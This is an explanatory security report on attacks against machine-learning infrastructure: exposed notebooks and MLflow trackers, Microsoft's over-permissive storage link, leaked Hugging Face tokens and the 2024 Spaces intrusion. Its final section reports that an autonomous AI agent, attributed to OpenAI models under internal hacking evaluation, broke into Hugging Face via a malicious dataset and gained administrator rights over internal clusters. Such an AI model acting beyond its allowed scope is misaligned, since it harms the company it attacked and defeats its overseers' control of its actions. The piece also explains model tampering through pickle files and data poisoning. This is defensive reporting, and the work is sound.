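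Microsoft reported cryptocurrency mining in both campaigns but no changes to models or data. However, anyone who can create a pipeline on a training cluster may be able to run code that changes either.

### Attacks on Jupyter servers, real and decoy

The clearest case on a real system is SCARLETEEL 2.0, an operation that the security company Sysdig described in 2023. The attackers broke into publicly exposed containers in a Kubernetes cluster, which ran the notebook interface JupyterLab. They then looked for credentials to the victim's Amazon cloud account. Sysdig did not name the victim.

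Among other places, the attackers looked in the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can collect temporary credentials for itself. Amazon's older version of the service answers any simple request from the machine, while the newer one first requires a session token. TechRepublic's *Scarleteel Targets AWS Fargate, Launches DDoS Campaigns* reports that the attackers succeeded against containers that used the older version. After getting in through the notebook, they also ran tools for exploring Amazon accounts and Kubernetes clusters, according to Sysdig's analysis, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance.

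Aqua Security found 51 exposed JupyterLab servers "in the wild", all with signs of exploitation, according to a news report reproduced on Vulners. On one, Aqua watched an attacker manually searching for other open systems. These servers are better evidence of real harm than a decoy would be. However, Aqua was investigating an attack campaign and may have found them because attackers were already using them, so they don't show that attackers reach every open notebook.

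Other well-known cases come from decoy systems. In October 2023, Cado Security's *Qubitstrike* described attackers who entered an exposed notebook, installed a cryptominer and tried to use stolen cloud credentials. Dark Reading reported that the credentials were bait, so the attempt showed what the attackers wanted without compromising a real account. Gould (2025), in *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer*, described a later mining campaign against Windows and Linux servers that Cado Security also observed on a decoy.

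Decoys are more useful for measuring how quickly attackers arrive. In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) left 18 kinds of unprotected server online for four weeks in mid-2021. They recorded 99 attacks on Jupyter Notebook, the first after two days, and 29 on JupyterLab, the first after five and a half days. They counted a visit as an attack only if the visitor ran a command. One visitor kept trying to shut down the JupyterLab server, apparently to stop others from abusing it.

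### MLflow: published flaws and observed attacks

Public vulnerability databases listed several serious flaws in MLflow in 2026. One let attackers overwrite other users' model files, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-2651*. Another, listed in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1640* (2026), let attackers run code on the tracking server without logging in. Neither record is evidence that anyone used the flaw.

There is evidence of attempts to exploit CVE-2026-2652, a flaw in MLflow's optional login. MLflow's server combines two web frameworks, and under a common setup the newer one checked credentials on only one group of URLs. The code let a request through when it found no permission rule for the URL. An owner who turned on the login would see a password prompt and reasonably assume the server was protected, but strangers could still list, submit and cancel jobs.

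MLflow released a fix in February, but the CVE entry did not appear until May. CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' servers, recorded the first attempt on 20 July. It then counted 352 signals from 129 internet addresses in 17 days, but did not say how many of these attempts succeeded. It classified 79% of them as aimed at taking over infrastructure and 5% as aimed at stealing data. That classification is hard to judge from the published exploit, which is a single request for a list of jobs.

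The evidence is stronger for CVE-2026-64849, a flaw in how MLflow handles webhooks, which are messages a server sends to a chosen web address when something happens. By default, anyone could use MLflow's function for testing a webhook. NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026) explains that MLflow checked that the address was not internal, but did not repeat the check if that address redirected the request elsewhere. An attacker could therefore make MLflow contact the cloud's metadata service and return the reply, which might contain credentials.

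The MLflow flaw became public on 2 August 2026 and received its CVE number on 17 August. Attacks began within hours of the number being assigned, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the same week. Arghire, in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, quotes the security company watchTowr as saying that attackers were using it to "exfiltrate cloud credentials and secrets". But watchTowr told Cyber Daily, in *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), that its evidence came from decoys, and described an "attempt to extract" credentials. Attackers were certainly using the flaw, though no organisation had publicly reported losing credentials through it.

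### What a tracker intruder could change

When a team trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score in its tracker, an intruder who can edit the scores can make the team choose a worse version without touching the data or the training code. The MLflow login flaw let outsiders add false traces, the step-by-step records that teams use to judge whether an AI application behaves correctly. CrowdSec says false traces can mislead teams in a similar way.

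An attacker who can write to an experiment tracker can replace a stored model, and the team might then deploy the altered file under the name of a version it has already tested. Files in some model formats can also run code when a program loads them, so a replaced file may give the attacker control of the next machine that opens it. The team can detect the change if it keeps a hash of the original file somewhere the tracker cannot overwrite.

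The credentials may matter most because a thief can use them, like keys stolen from a training machine, to access the data store directly, without the access appearing in MLflow's own records. CrowdSec therefore advises giving the tracker only the storage and database permissions it needs.

### How scanners count open servers

On 3 June 2021, Karl and colleagues scanned about 3.5 billion internet addresses in 22 hours, using 64 rented machines. They first looked for addresses that accepted connections on any of 12 ports, then requested a web page from each and searched it for text typical of the 18 programs in their study. Finally, they checked for exposure by requesting a page that only a logged-in user should see, without running any code on the server.

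About 2.5 million servers ran one of the programs, but the last step found that only 4,221, or about one in 600, let a stranger in. Commercial scans often publish a figure from the second step. Bitsight's *Lfprojects Mlflow Global Footprint* showed 655 MLflow servers in the United States in mid-2026, 46.39% of the total, which implies about 1,400 worldwide. It did not report how many required a login. Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterhub Global Footprint*, which covers a version of Jupyter that serves many users, and *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* also omit this number.

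| Scan | Software | Servers found | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl and colleagues, June 2021 | Jupyter Notebook | 9,549 | 313 (3.3%) |
| Karl and colleagues, June 2021 | JupyterLab | 1,369 | 53 (3.9%) |
| Bitsight, mid-2026 | JupyterHub | About 8,750 | Not given |
| Bitsight, mid-2026 | JupyterLab | About 73 | Not given |
| Bitsight, mid-2026 | MLflow | About 1,400 | Not given |

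The apparent 95% drop in public JupyterLab servers over five years probably reflects a difference in counting. Bitsight's scanner may identify JupyterLab differently or count many of its servers as JupyterHub. Applying the 2021 percentages to the 2026 totals would also be unreliable, especially for JupyterHub, which exists partly to manage logins. Dark Reading's *Data Scientists, Watch Out* cites an older Shodan scan in which less than 1% of roughly 10,000 Jupyter servers were open, a much lower share than Karl and colleagues found.

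Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The tools it names mostly run language models or connect them to other software, so the total is a poor measure of exposed notebooks or trackers. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports that Jupyter servers "still routinely run without a password" and that MLflow servers leak entire training pipelines, but gives no count of either.

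Even a scan that tests for a login can count too many servers. A good decoy looks like a real server, and a machine whose address changes during the scan may appear twice. Karl and colleagues also had to discard 3 million machines that seemed to accept connections on every port but ran none of the software they were looking for. The total also depends on whether a scan counts services or addresses. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), a survey of servers that connect AI programs to outside tools, found 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses, or 43% more services than addresses.

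Scanners miss programs on unusual ports, machines that are briefly offline, and sites that share an address and respond only to their own domain name, so Karl and colleagues consider their total a lower bound. An outside scan also cannot detect a notebook that is open to everyone inside a university network, although an intruder who already controls one computer there could use it.

Repeated scans showed that more than half of the 4,221 servers were still unprotected after four weeks, and that notebooks stayed open longer than build systems. Owners, or possibly attackers locking out rivals, had secured only 139 servers while keeping them online. Most of the others that were no longer exposed had become unreachable.

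### Why the login is missing, and what changed at Jupyter

Developers designed many of these tools for a researcher's own computer or a private network, where a login slows people down and seems to add little. With cloud computing, people began running the same tools on rented machines that they had to reach from elsewhere. Some projects still advertise having no login as a quick way to get started. Others warn their users. The makers of Polynote, a notebook program, say that its usefulness depends on running code remotely and that users must secure it themselves, much as Anyscale argued about Ray. Karl and colleagues found eight Polynote servers, all of them open, but their scan would have missed any that careful users kept off the internet.

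Jupyter Notebook began requiring a password or token by default with version 4.3, in December 2016. Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebook unwittingly opens huge server security hole* reports that earlier versions had no default protection and that researchers had found more than 350 open servers. A similar number, 313, were found in 2021, but they were only 3.3% of the Jupyter Notebook servers online. The share was 60.2% for Hadoop, a data-processing system that still required no login by default, and 7.9% for Zeppelin, a notebook program that also had no default login. Zeppelin is the fairer comparison because people use it for work similar to Jupyter's, and it suggests that Jupyter's new default helped less than the Hadoop figure would indicate.

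Karl and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which versions the remaining open notebooks ran. In one passage they say that 80% ran very old versions, which made up less than 5% of all installations. In another they say that most ran releases from slightly after the change, so their owners must have turned the protection off. Both statements can be true only if "very old" includes releases from after 2016. Some users did turn it off. After the update locked people out of notebooks they had used for years, an answer on the programming site Stack Overflow explained how to remove the password but warned that this was very unsafe. The question had more than 80,000 views.

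Pluto Security found that in 2026 jupyter-mcp-server, a newer tool that lets AI agents work in Jupyter notebooks, accepted some requests without a login, as older tools had. An outsider could redirect an agent's connection to a different notebook server. The tool also did not check which website a request came from, so a malicious page could reach it through the user's browser by DNS rebinding, which had also worked against Ray.

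## Microsoft's 38-terabyte storage link, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI research division put a download link for image-recognition models in a public GitHub repository. The security company Wiz examined the link in June 2023 and found that it also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files in the same storage account. The link reportedly let anyone overwrite or delete files too, including the models that other researchers were downloading. Unlike the notebooks and dashboards that had no login, the storage account was set to private, but the link itself granted access.

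The repository, robust-models-transfer, accompanied a research project described in Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*. The team had trained models to resist small image changes meant to fool a classifier. The team offered all the models for download so that others could train them further for their own tasks, a practice called transfer learning. Anything wrong with the files could therefore have spread to other people's models.

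### How a signed link works

Owners of storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can share files by adding a shared access signature (SAS) token to the end of a web address. The token contains a signature and settings that control what the link gives access to, what its holder can do there and when it expires. Anyone with the full address can use the link without an account or password.

Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* explains that the program creating the link computes a code, called the signature, from the link's settings and the storage account's secret key. Azure repeats the calculation for each request. If someone with the link changes "read" to "write" in the address, the codes no longer match and Azure refuses the request.

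Suppose a laboratory keeps everything in one storage account, with separate areas for models, datasets and staff backups. An engineer who wants outsiders to download one set of models could create either of these links:

| | Link to one folder | Link to the whole account |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | The folder of public models | Models, datasets and backups |
| What the holder may do | Read | Read, list, write and delete |
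| Expiry | In seven days | In 2051 |
| If the holder edits the address to point at the backups | Azure refuses | Azure sends the files |

Both links would download the right models, so the engineer might never notice the difference. The last row follows from what each signature covers. A folder link, which Microsoft's *Create a service SAS* describes, has a signature tied to that folder. An account link, the type Microsoft's researchers had published, has a signature that covers the account's name but no particular file, so it stays valid when the holder edits the rest of the address.

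### From a 15-month link to a 30-year one

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, the expiry date changed to 6 October 2051. The signature on the link's access token covers the expiry date, so nobody can extend an existing token. Someone with access to the account key must have signed a new token and published it, probably because the downloads had stopped working.

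Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage, and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft revoked it two days later, replaced it on GitHub on 7 July and finished its investigation on 16 August. Both companies published their accounts on 18 September.

Full control of the account is documented only for the second of the two tokens, which worked for about 20 months. The exposure is usually counted from July 2020, or just under three years, but Wiz's timeline combines the two tokens and does not specify what the first allowed.

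### Two accounts of what was exposed

Wiz reported that the account contained disk backups of two employees' workstations. The backups included passwords for Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 messages sent by 359 employees on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Microsoft (2023) described the same material as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their messages with colleagues. It did not mention passwords or keys, or give the number of messages or the total amount of data.

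These descriptions are compatible, since two people could have exchanged that many messages with a few hundred colleagues. Microsoft also said that no customer data was exposed, and Wiz did not report finding any. Microsoft's statement that "no other internal services were put at risk" is harder to accept without further explanation, because a leaked password puts a service at risk for as long as it works. Microsoft may have closed the two employees' accounts when they left, but it did not say so in its post or give the dates they left.

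Wiz wrote that the 38 terabytes included the backups but did not itemise the rest. The Record's headline, *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*, nevertheless attributes the whole total to workstations, and Fortune (2023) called it "38TB of personal data".

### Permission to overwrite the models

According to Wiz, the token gave "full control" of the account instead of read-only access. A SAS token's permissions appear in the URL, so Wiz could find this out without overwriting anything. A stranger could have replaced a model with an altered file of the same name. The GitHub repository only linked to the storage account, so its history would not have shown the change.

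Microsoft called the token "overly-permissive", but its account of the incident covers only reading. Microsoft does not say whether the link also allowed writing, although it advises customers to limit links to the permissions they need, such as read-only. Its post does not disclose that the published models had been at risk.

An altered file could have done harm as soon as someone loaded it, because the models were saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild an object. Some instructions create a number or text, while others import a function by name and call it with values from the file. A legitimate model may use such a call to read its weights into memory. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands.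 The commands run during loading, before the model classifies any images, and the file can still produce a working model.

The official documentation for Python's *pickle* format warns against loading any file "that could have been tampered with". Wiz attributed the format of Microsoft's files to TensorFlow. The project used PyTorch, which saves models with pickle, but the mistake does not affect Wiz's argument.

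Code in a replacement model would have run with the permissions of whoever loaded it. It could have copied that person's keys, as the malicious LiteLLM releases did in 2026, or changed other files on a training machine. Wiz overstated the danger when it wrote that "every user who trusts Microsoft's GitHub repository would've been infected". The code would have run only on machines that loaded the replacement, and people who had downloaded the model before the swap would still have had a clean copy.

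In November 2022, more than two years after the link first appeared, PyTorch added a restricted loader that blocks calls to any function outside a short approved list. PyTorch did not make it the default until version 2.6, after Microsoft had revoked the link, so until then it protected only users who chose it. The loader also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model the loader could not open. Some libraries switch the loader off to keep such models working.

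An attacker could also have changed the weights without adding any code. The restricted loader would have accepted that file, and switching to SafeTensors, a format that stores only weights, would not have helped. Researchers who trained the altered model further might have carried the change into their own models, although the extra training could have weakened it. As with models stored in a tracker, they could have caught the swap by checking the file against a separately kept hash.

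Attackers have used malicious pickle files elsewhere. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, records models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded them. The files were deliberately broken so that the malicious instructions ran before loading failed. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because it could check only files it could read to the end. Those attackers had to persuade people to try an unfamiliar model, whereas someone who used Microsoft's link, or one of the Hugging Face tokens with write permission that leaked in 2023, could have replaced a model people already trusted.

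Pickle is now less common in new projects. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle-based models in 9.3% of recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face, while Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9% of all popular repositories in March 2025. The two studies chose their repositories differently, so the gap does not measure a decline. Older models are still heavily used. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads from repositories that contain pickle models, from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two years. Most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a SafeTensors copy.

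### Whether anyone else used the link

Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reported that any file had been changed or that anyone except Wiz had accessed the private data. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that nobody else did. Microsoft said its investigation had found no risk to customers, which is a narrower conclusion than that nobody else had accessed the data, and it did not say what records the investigators had.

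Microsoft may have had few records of who used the link. Azure logs individual requests made with SAS tokens only if the owner turns on logging for the storage account, which can be expensive for busy accounts. Otherwise, according to Wiz, Azure keeps aggregate figures for up to 93 days. On the day Microsoft revoked the link, those figures would have reached back only to late March 2023. They would also have been hard to interpret, because legitimate downloads of the models used the same token that an intruder would have used.

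Microsoft did not report comparing the stored models with copies kept elsewhere, which could have revealed tampering. The history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) shows that one of the project's researchers uploaded its models to Hugging Face on the day the link was replaced on GitHub. It does not record where the files came from. If they came from the exposed account, any alterations would have been copied too.

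### Why the links are hard to count and revoke

Azure administrators cannot list the account links in circulation. When someone creates one in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and computes the signature itself, so Azure has no record of the link. A link appears in the request logs only once somebody uses it. An intruder who briefly obtains the key can therefore sign a link valid for decades and return later, and Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers were already doing this.

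Revoking one account link means replacing the key that signed it, which also disables every other link signed with that key. An administrator who doesn't know how many such links exist cannot predict what will stop working. Microsoft told customers in its post that they could revoke links to a container, one area of an account, without changing the key. That method requires a stored access policy, a set of rules that Azure keeps and the owner can withdraw. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* states that account links do not support these policies, so the advice would not have helped with the type of link its researchers had published.

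Microsoft said the SAS feature had no security flaw and that users had to manage the tokens properly. Wiz blamed the lack of central control over the tokens. Both companies had a commercial interest, since Microsoft sells the storage and Wiz sells software that finds such links. The feature worked as documented, but it gave administrators no reliable way to notice a colleague's mistake.

Microsoft regularly scans the full history of its public repositories. Its scanner had found this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft said it had fixed the cause. It also extended the detection it supplies to GitHub from links to sensitive files, such as private keys, to any SAS token that has excessive permissions or lasts too long.

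Owners can now also set a maximum lifetime for an account's links and block any that exceed it, according to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*. In 2023, Microsoft recommended such policies only for detecting long-lived links. Owners still have to set the limit themselves, and by default Azure lets an overlong link work and, at most, logs its use.

Microsoft now recommends a different type of link, described in its *Create a user delegation SAS*. The creator signs it with a key obtained through their own login instead of the account key, and it lasts at most seven days. It therefore suits a transfer between colleagues better than a permanent public download, which would need a new link every week. For public files, Wiz recommended a separate storage account, so that a link with too much access would not expose private files.

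### Clearview AI and other exposed stores

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with police customers, had a similar exposure in April 2020. According to MITRE, its private code repository required a password but let anyone register an account. A researcher from the security company SpiderSilk got in and found working credentials, access tokens for the chat service Slack and keys to cloud storage that held about 70,000 video samples. Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software*, which draws on TechCrunch's report, says the server also stored the company's apps, including unreleased versions.

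Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said that no personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers had been exposed, according to IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI's internal data*. If the videos showed recognisable people, his claim about personally identifiable information is hard to accept. MITRE, by contrast, overstates the risk when it writes that access to the training data would let an attacker make the deployed model misidentify people. Its summary does not establish that Clearview trained on these videos or that the keys allowed anyone to change them, whereas there is better evidence of write access in Microsoft's case.

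MITRE also summarises a Trend Micro search, published in 2023 and later, which found more than 8,000 private container image registries exposed to the internet. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to write to them, and the images in the exposed registries contained over 1,000 different AI models. MITRE classes the case as an exercise by researchers and does not report that anyone had altered a model.

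## Leaked Hugging Face tokens and the 2024 Spaces intrusion

In November 2023, the security company Lasso found 1,681 working Hugging Face access tokens in public code online. Like Microsoft's storage link, each token worked for anyone who had it, and some allowed changes to well-known models. Six months later, Hugging Face detected an intruder in Spaces, its service for hosting demonstration apps, and suspected that the intruder had read some of the credentials users stored there. No evidence emerged in either case that a model or dataset had been altered.

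### What a token can reach

In 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 2 million public models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces on its website, the Hub. Each has its own repository, owned by a person or organisation. Owners can make repositories private, so the Hub also holds unreleased models and training data.

Programs log in to the Hub with an access token. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token can download everything its owner can, including the private repositories of organisations the owner belongs to. A write token can also change every repository its owner can. A fine-grained token works only for the repositories and actions its owner selects.

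The damage a stolen write token can do depends on whose it is. A student's token may give access to only a few experiments, but an attacker holding the token of an engineer with write access to a large laboratory's whole account could replace any model the laboratory publishes there. Programs usually request a model by name and receive the newest version, so anyone who downloaded it that way after the swap would get the altered files. A training script that loads a dataset by name would fetch altered data in the same way. Teams that request a fixed version, or already have a copy, would be safe.

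### Lasso's search in November 2023

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text that looked like a token. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so Lanyado repeated the search for each possible pair of opening letters to split the results into smaller groups. Hugging Face's search was less precise and took more adjusting.

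Lasso then sent each token to "whoami", a Hugging Face function that identifies a token's owner. If the token still worked, the reply gave the owner's email address, the organisations they belonged to and their permissions in each. The count of 1,681 therefore excludes tokens their owners had already cancelled.

Of the valid tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reported that 655 organisations' tokens had write permission, but Lanyado gives that number for users.

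Lanyado reports that the tokens gave full read and write access to the accounts of three organisations with widely used language models: Meta (Llama 2), BigScience Workshop (Bloom) and EleutherAI (Pythia). The tokens also allowed changes to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. An attacker could have used this access for data poisoning, which is altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker could also have copied more than 10,000 private models.

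In two cases, both research demonstrations on live accounts, Lasso went further than checking permissions. It created an empty model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account, and it downloaded a private Microsoft model with an organisation token, an older type that belonged to an organisation instead of a person. Hugging Face had announced the end of these tokens and its software refused them, but its servers still accepted them for reading.

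Creating an empty repository does not quite prove that Lasso could have overwritten Llama 2, because Hugging Face has a contributor role that lets users create repositories in an organisation but change only their own. Lanyado's claim of full access must be based on the permissions that "whoami" returned, which would have shown whether the token had more than contributor access.

Lasso showed that the leaked tokens could be used to tamper with models and datasets. Lanyado reports no altered model or dataset and no sign that anyone else had used the tokens, but does not describe looking for either. A change made with a stolen token would normally appear in the repository's history under the owner's name.

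Lasso, which sells security for language models, wrote in its headline that the leak left "millions" of users vulnerable. The article supports this only with the models' download figures, which do not count users.

Many of the organisations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens and removed the code on the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face stopped accepting organisation tokens for reading.

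### The Spaces intrusion of May 2024

An app in a Space often needs credentials, such as an OpenAI key if it sends questions to an OpenAI model. The owner enters the key on a settings page as a "secret", and Hugging Face passes it to the running app as an environment variable. This keeps the key out of the app's public code, but it gathers many people's credentials in one place. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) later reported 132,853 public Spaces that used 253,755 secrets between them. The secrets can be Hugging Face tokens, keys to paid AI services, or passwords for databases and cloud accounts.

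On Friday 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week. Its notice, quoted in TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*, said it had "suspicions that a subset of Spaces' secrets could have been accessed". The company revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens among those secrets, emailed their owners, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement and data protection authorities. SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* adds that the company called in outside forensic experts.

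Hugging Face could revoke only its own tokens. An OpenAI key or a database password stayed valid until its owner replaced it, so Hugging Face advised users to refresh any key or token. It again recommended replacing access tokens after the July 2026 intrusion.

Hugging Face confirmed the access but said only that it suspected secrets had been read, and later accounts often omit this distinction. Heimdal's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breached Authentication Tokens Stolen* treats the theft as certain, and Gu and colleagues write that the intrusion "compromised multiple users' secrets". *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) is more careful, concluding only that Hugging Face detected access involving its store of secrets and treated the credentials there as potentially exposed.

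Hugging Face did not disclose how many users the intrusion affected or how the intruder got in, and it did not immediately answer reporters' questions, according to SC Magazine's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. The company also did not say in its notice whether anyone had used the secrets afterwards. This is the most serious gap for training pipelines, because an intruder who copied a write token could have changed a model or dataset before Hugging Face revoked the token, and revoking it would not have undone the change.

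One possible way in was through two flaws in Gradio, a popular toolkit for building the web pages of AI apps, that let outsiders read a Space's secrets. The security company Horizon3 had reported them in December 2023. Hugging Face fixed Gradio within days, but a Space generally keeps the version it started with until its owner updates it. On 2 June 2024, two days after the announcement, Horizon3 restarted an old test Space and could still read its secrets. Many other Spaces also ran outdated versions of Gradio.

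Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets* (2024) reports that the researchers had "no idea" whether anyone had stolen secrets this way. Stealing secrets from outdated Spaces one at a time would fit Hugging Face's phrase "a subset", but so would many other routes. Wiz had shown earlier in 2024 how a malicious model could break out of its container and reach other models on Hugging Face's machines, according to The Stack's *Hugging Face left with split lip*, but this isn't evidence of how the intruder got in either.

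Horizon3's finding mattered for the clean-up because a user who followed Hugging Face's advice and put new keys into an outdated Space could have had those stolen too. Over the following week, Hugging Face set its firewall to block the known attacks and told owners of outdated Spaces to upgrade. Horizon3 expected attackers to find ways around the firewall eventually.

### What Hugging Face repaired

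Hugging Face removed organisation tokens to make activity easier to trace and audit. When several colleagues share one token, its usage log can't show which of them acted, or whether an outsider did.

Hugging Face also adopted a key management service for the secrets in Spaces. Such a service usually keeps encryption keys apart from the encrypted data and decrypts a secret only for an approved program, so an intruder who copies only the stored data can't read it. However, an app needs the readable secret, so encryption cannot protect a secret that leaks from the app. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 Spaces whose code seemed to write secrets into logs that outsiders could read. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks.

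The third repair, making fine-grained tokens the default, limits what a thief can do with a token once it has leaked. Suppose an engineer has write access to all of a laboratory's repositories and builds an app that needs to download one private model. Any of three tokens would make the app work:

| If a thief copies the token from the app, can they... | Write token | Read token | Fine-grained token, read access to one model |
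|---|---|---|---|
| download the model the app uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| download the laboratory's private datasets? | Yes | Yes | No |
| replace the laboratory's most popular model? | Yes | No | No |

A fine-grained token gives less protection when it is used for publishing. A program that uploads new versions of a popular model needs write access to that model's repository, so an attacker with its leaked token could change the model even if the token gave access to nothing else. Hugging Face now offers trusted publishing, as PyPI does, so that automated uploads don't need a stored token.

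In 2024 Hugging Face also promised to retire the ordinary read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything they did. Its documentation still listed both types in August 2026. Organisations on paid plans can refuse these tokens, but Hugging Face accepts them by default. The owner of a fine-grained token can also make it as broad as a write token. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) includes "Full Access" and "Read-Only" among its ready-made sets of permissions.

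### Newer counts of leaked AI credentials

Companies and universities have since searched for leaked keys on a larger scale. GitGuardian's *AI Secrets Spread Fast* covers all public code added to GitHub in 2025, and Wiz's *Exposure Report* covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Gu and colleagues searched the code and container images of apps on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. In *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched the home pages of about 10 million websites.

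| Count | Did the researchers test the keys? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, 2025 | Not required for an alert | Hugging Face keys leaked more than 130,000 times |
| Wiz, 2025 | Yes | 65% of companies with a GitHub presence had a leak |
| Gu and colleagues, 2024–2025 | No test described | 3,418 different credentials, including 125 Hugging Face keys |
| Demir and colleagues, September 2025 | Yes | 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI |

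GitGuardian's figure is about 77 times Lasso's, but the two are not comparable. GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* shows that its detector can check whether a key works but also raises alerts for keys that do not. GitGuardian's 2025 total was about the same as its 2024 total, but *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), also from GitGuardian, reports that public code submissions rose 43%. Hugging Face leaks per submission therefore fell by roughly 30%. Leaks of all AI-service credentials rose 81% that year, to about 1.28 million.

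Testing whether leaked keys work greatly reduces the count. Demir and colleagues started with about 2 million strings that looked like keys, but fewer than one in a thousand worked. Most of the rest came from a loose search pattern for GitHub keys that also matched ordinary tracking codes. OpenAI's keys are easier to recognise, yet only 181 of 1,037 worked, mainly because owners had already cancelled or replaced the others. Hugging Face's tokens also begin with a recognisable prefix, so GitGuardian's total probably contains many real tokens that no longer work.

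Wiz looked in places that ordinary scans miss, such as old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts. Its 65% figure is the share of companies that had leaked at least one key, however little access the key gave. At one company, which Wiz did not name, a Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models, and employees' Weights & Biases keys exposed the training data of many more models. Wiz does not say whether the token allowed changes.

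Gu and colleagues found that one careless upload can spread a secret to many apps. An official app on the hosting service Replicate contained a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's team, and the same token was in the container images of 76 other apps. Hugging Face scans uploads for secrets, but many secrets had got past the scans.

GitGuardian and Wiz sell tools that find leaked credentials, so large numbers help their business. Several of Gu's co-authors work for QI-ANXIN, a Chinese security company. Demir and colleagues are university researchers, and their count also has the most fully documented test, although it did not include Hugging Face keys.

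KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left a key exposed on GitHub for two months. Anyone could have used it to query the company's private models, some of which were apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. The keys that Demir and colleagues found had stayed online longer, for 12 months on average.

Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies about leaked keys either failed to reach the company or got no reply. Hugging Face now lets anyone who finds one of its tokens cancel it immediately, without the owner's permission, and emails the owner afterwards.

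## The malicious dataset that breached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded datasets. The agent, a program that uses language models to choose and carry out its own steps, started from one machine and gained administrator rights over several of the company's internal clusters. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability in an internal evaluation. Hugging Face published a detailed account of the breach, though it had not disclosed how an intruder got into Spaces in 2024.

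### Why a dataset host runs programs on uploads

People share datasets in many file formats, including spreadsheets and compressed image archives. Hugging Face uses machines called workers to open uploaded datasets, convert them to a common format and show sample rows on a web page, so visitors can see what a dataset contains without downloading a huge file. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, so workers open files from strangers, and the point where a file reaches a worker is a trust boundary.

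A file that contains no code can still misdirect the program that opens it. HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers, lets a file describe a table and name another file that holds the numbers. A laboratory can use this feature to describe an enormous recording without copying it. To preview the table, the worker opens the named file and shows its contents as rows. An uploader who names a file on the worker that contains passwords can therefore read the passwords in the preview.

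A configuration file can even make the worker run code. The file lists where the parts of a dataset are, and it may avoid repeating long addresses by using templates, which are text with blanks for a program to fill in. Jinja2, a common template tool for Python, accepts small expressions in the blanks. An unrestricted expression can get from a harmless object to Python's built-in functions, including those that run code. Security researchers call this template injection. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, Hugging Face's Transformers library already processed the templates supplied with language models in a restricted environment to limit this danger.

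### Two accounts of the way in

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, three days after the agent's last recorded action. The notice described two flaws that each let a dataset run code on a worker: a loader that accepted outside code and a template injection in a configuration file. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary also lists the template injection, but instead of the loader flaw it describes an HDF5 file that made the worker reveal its own files.

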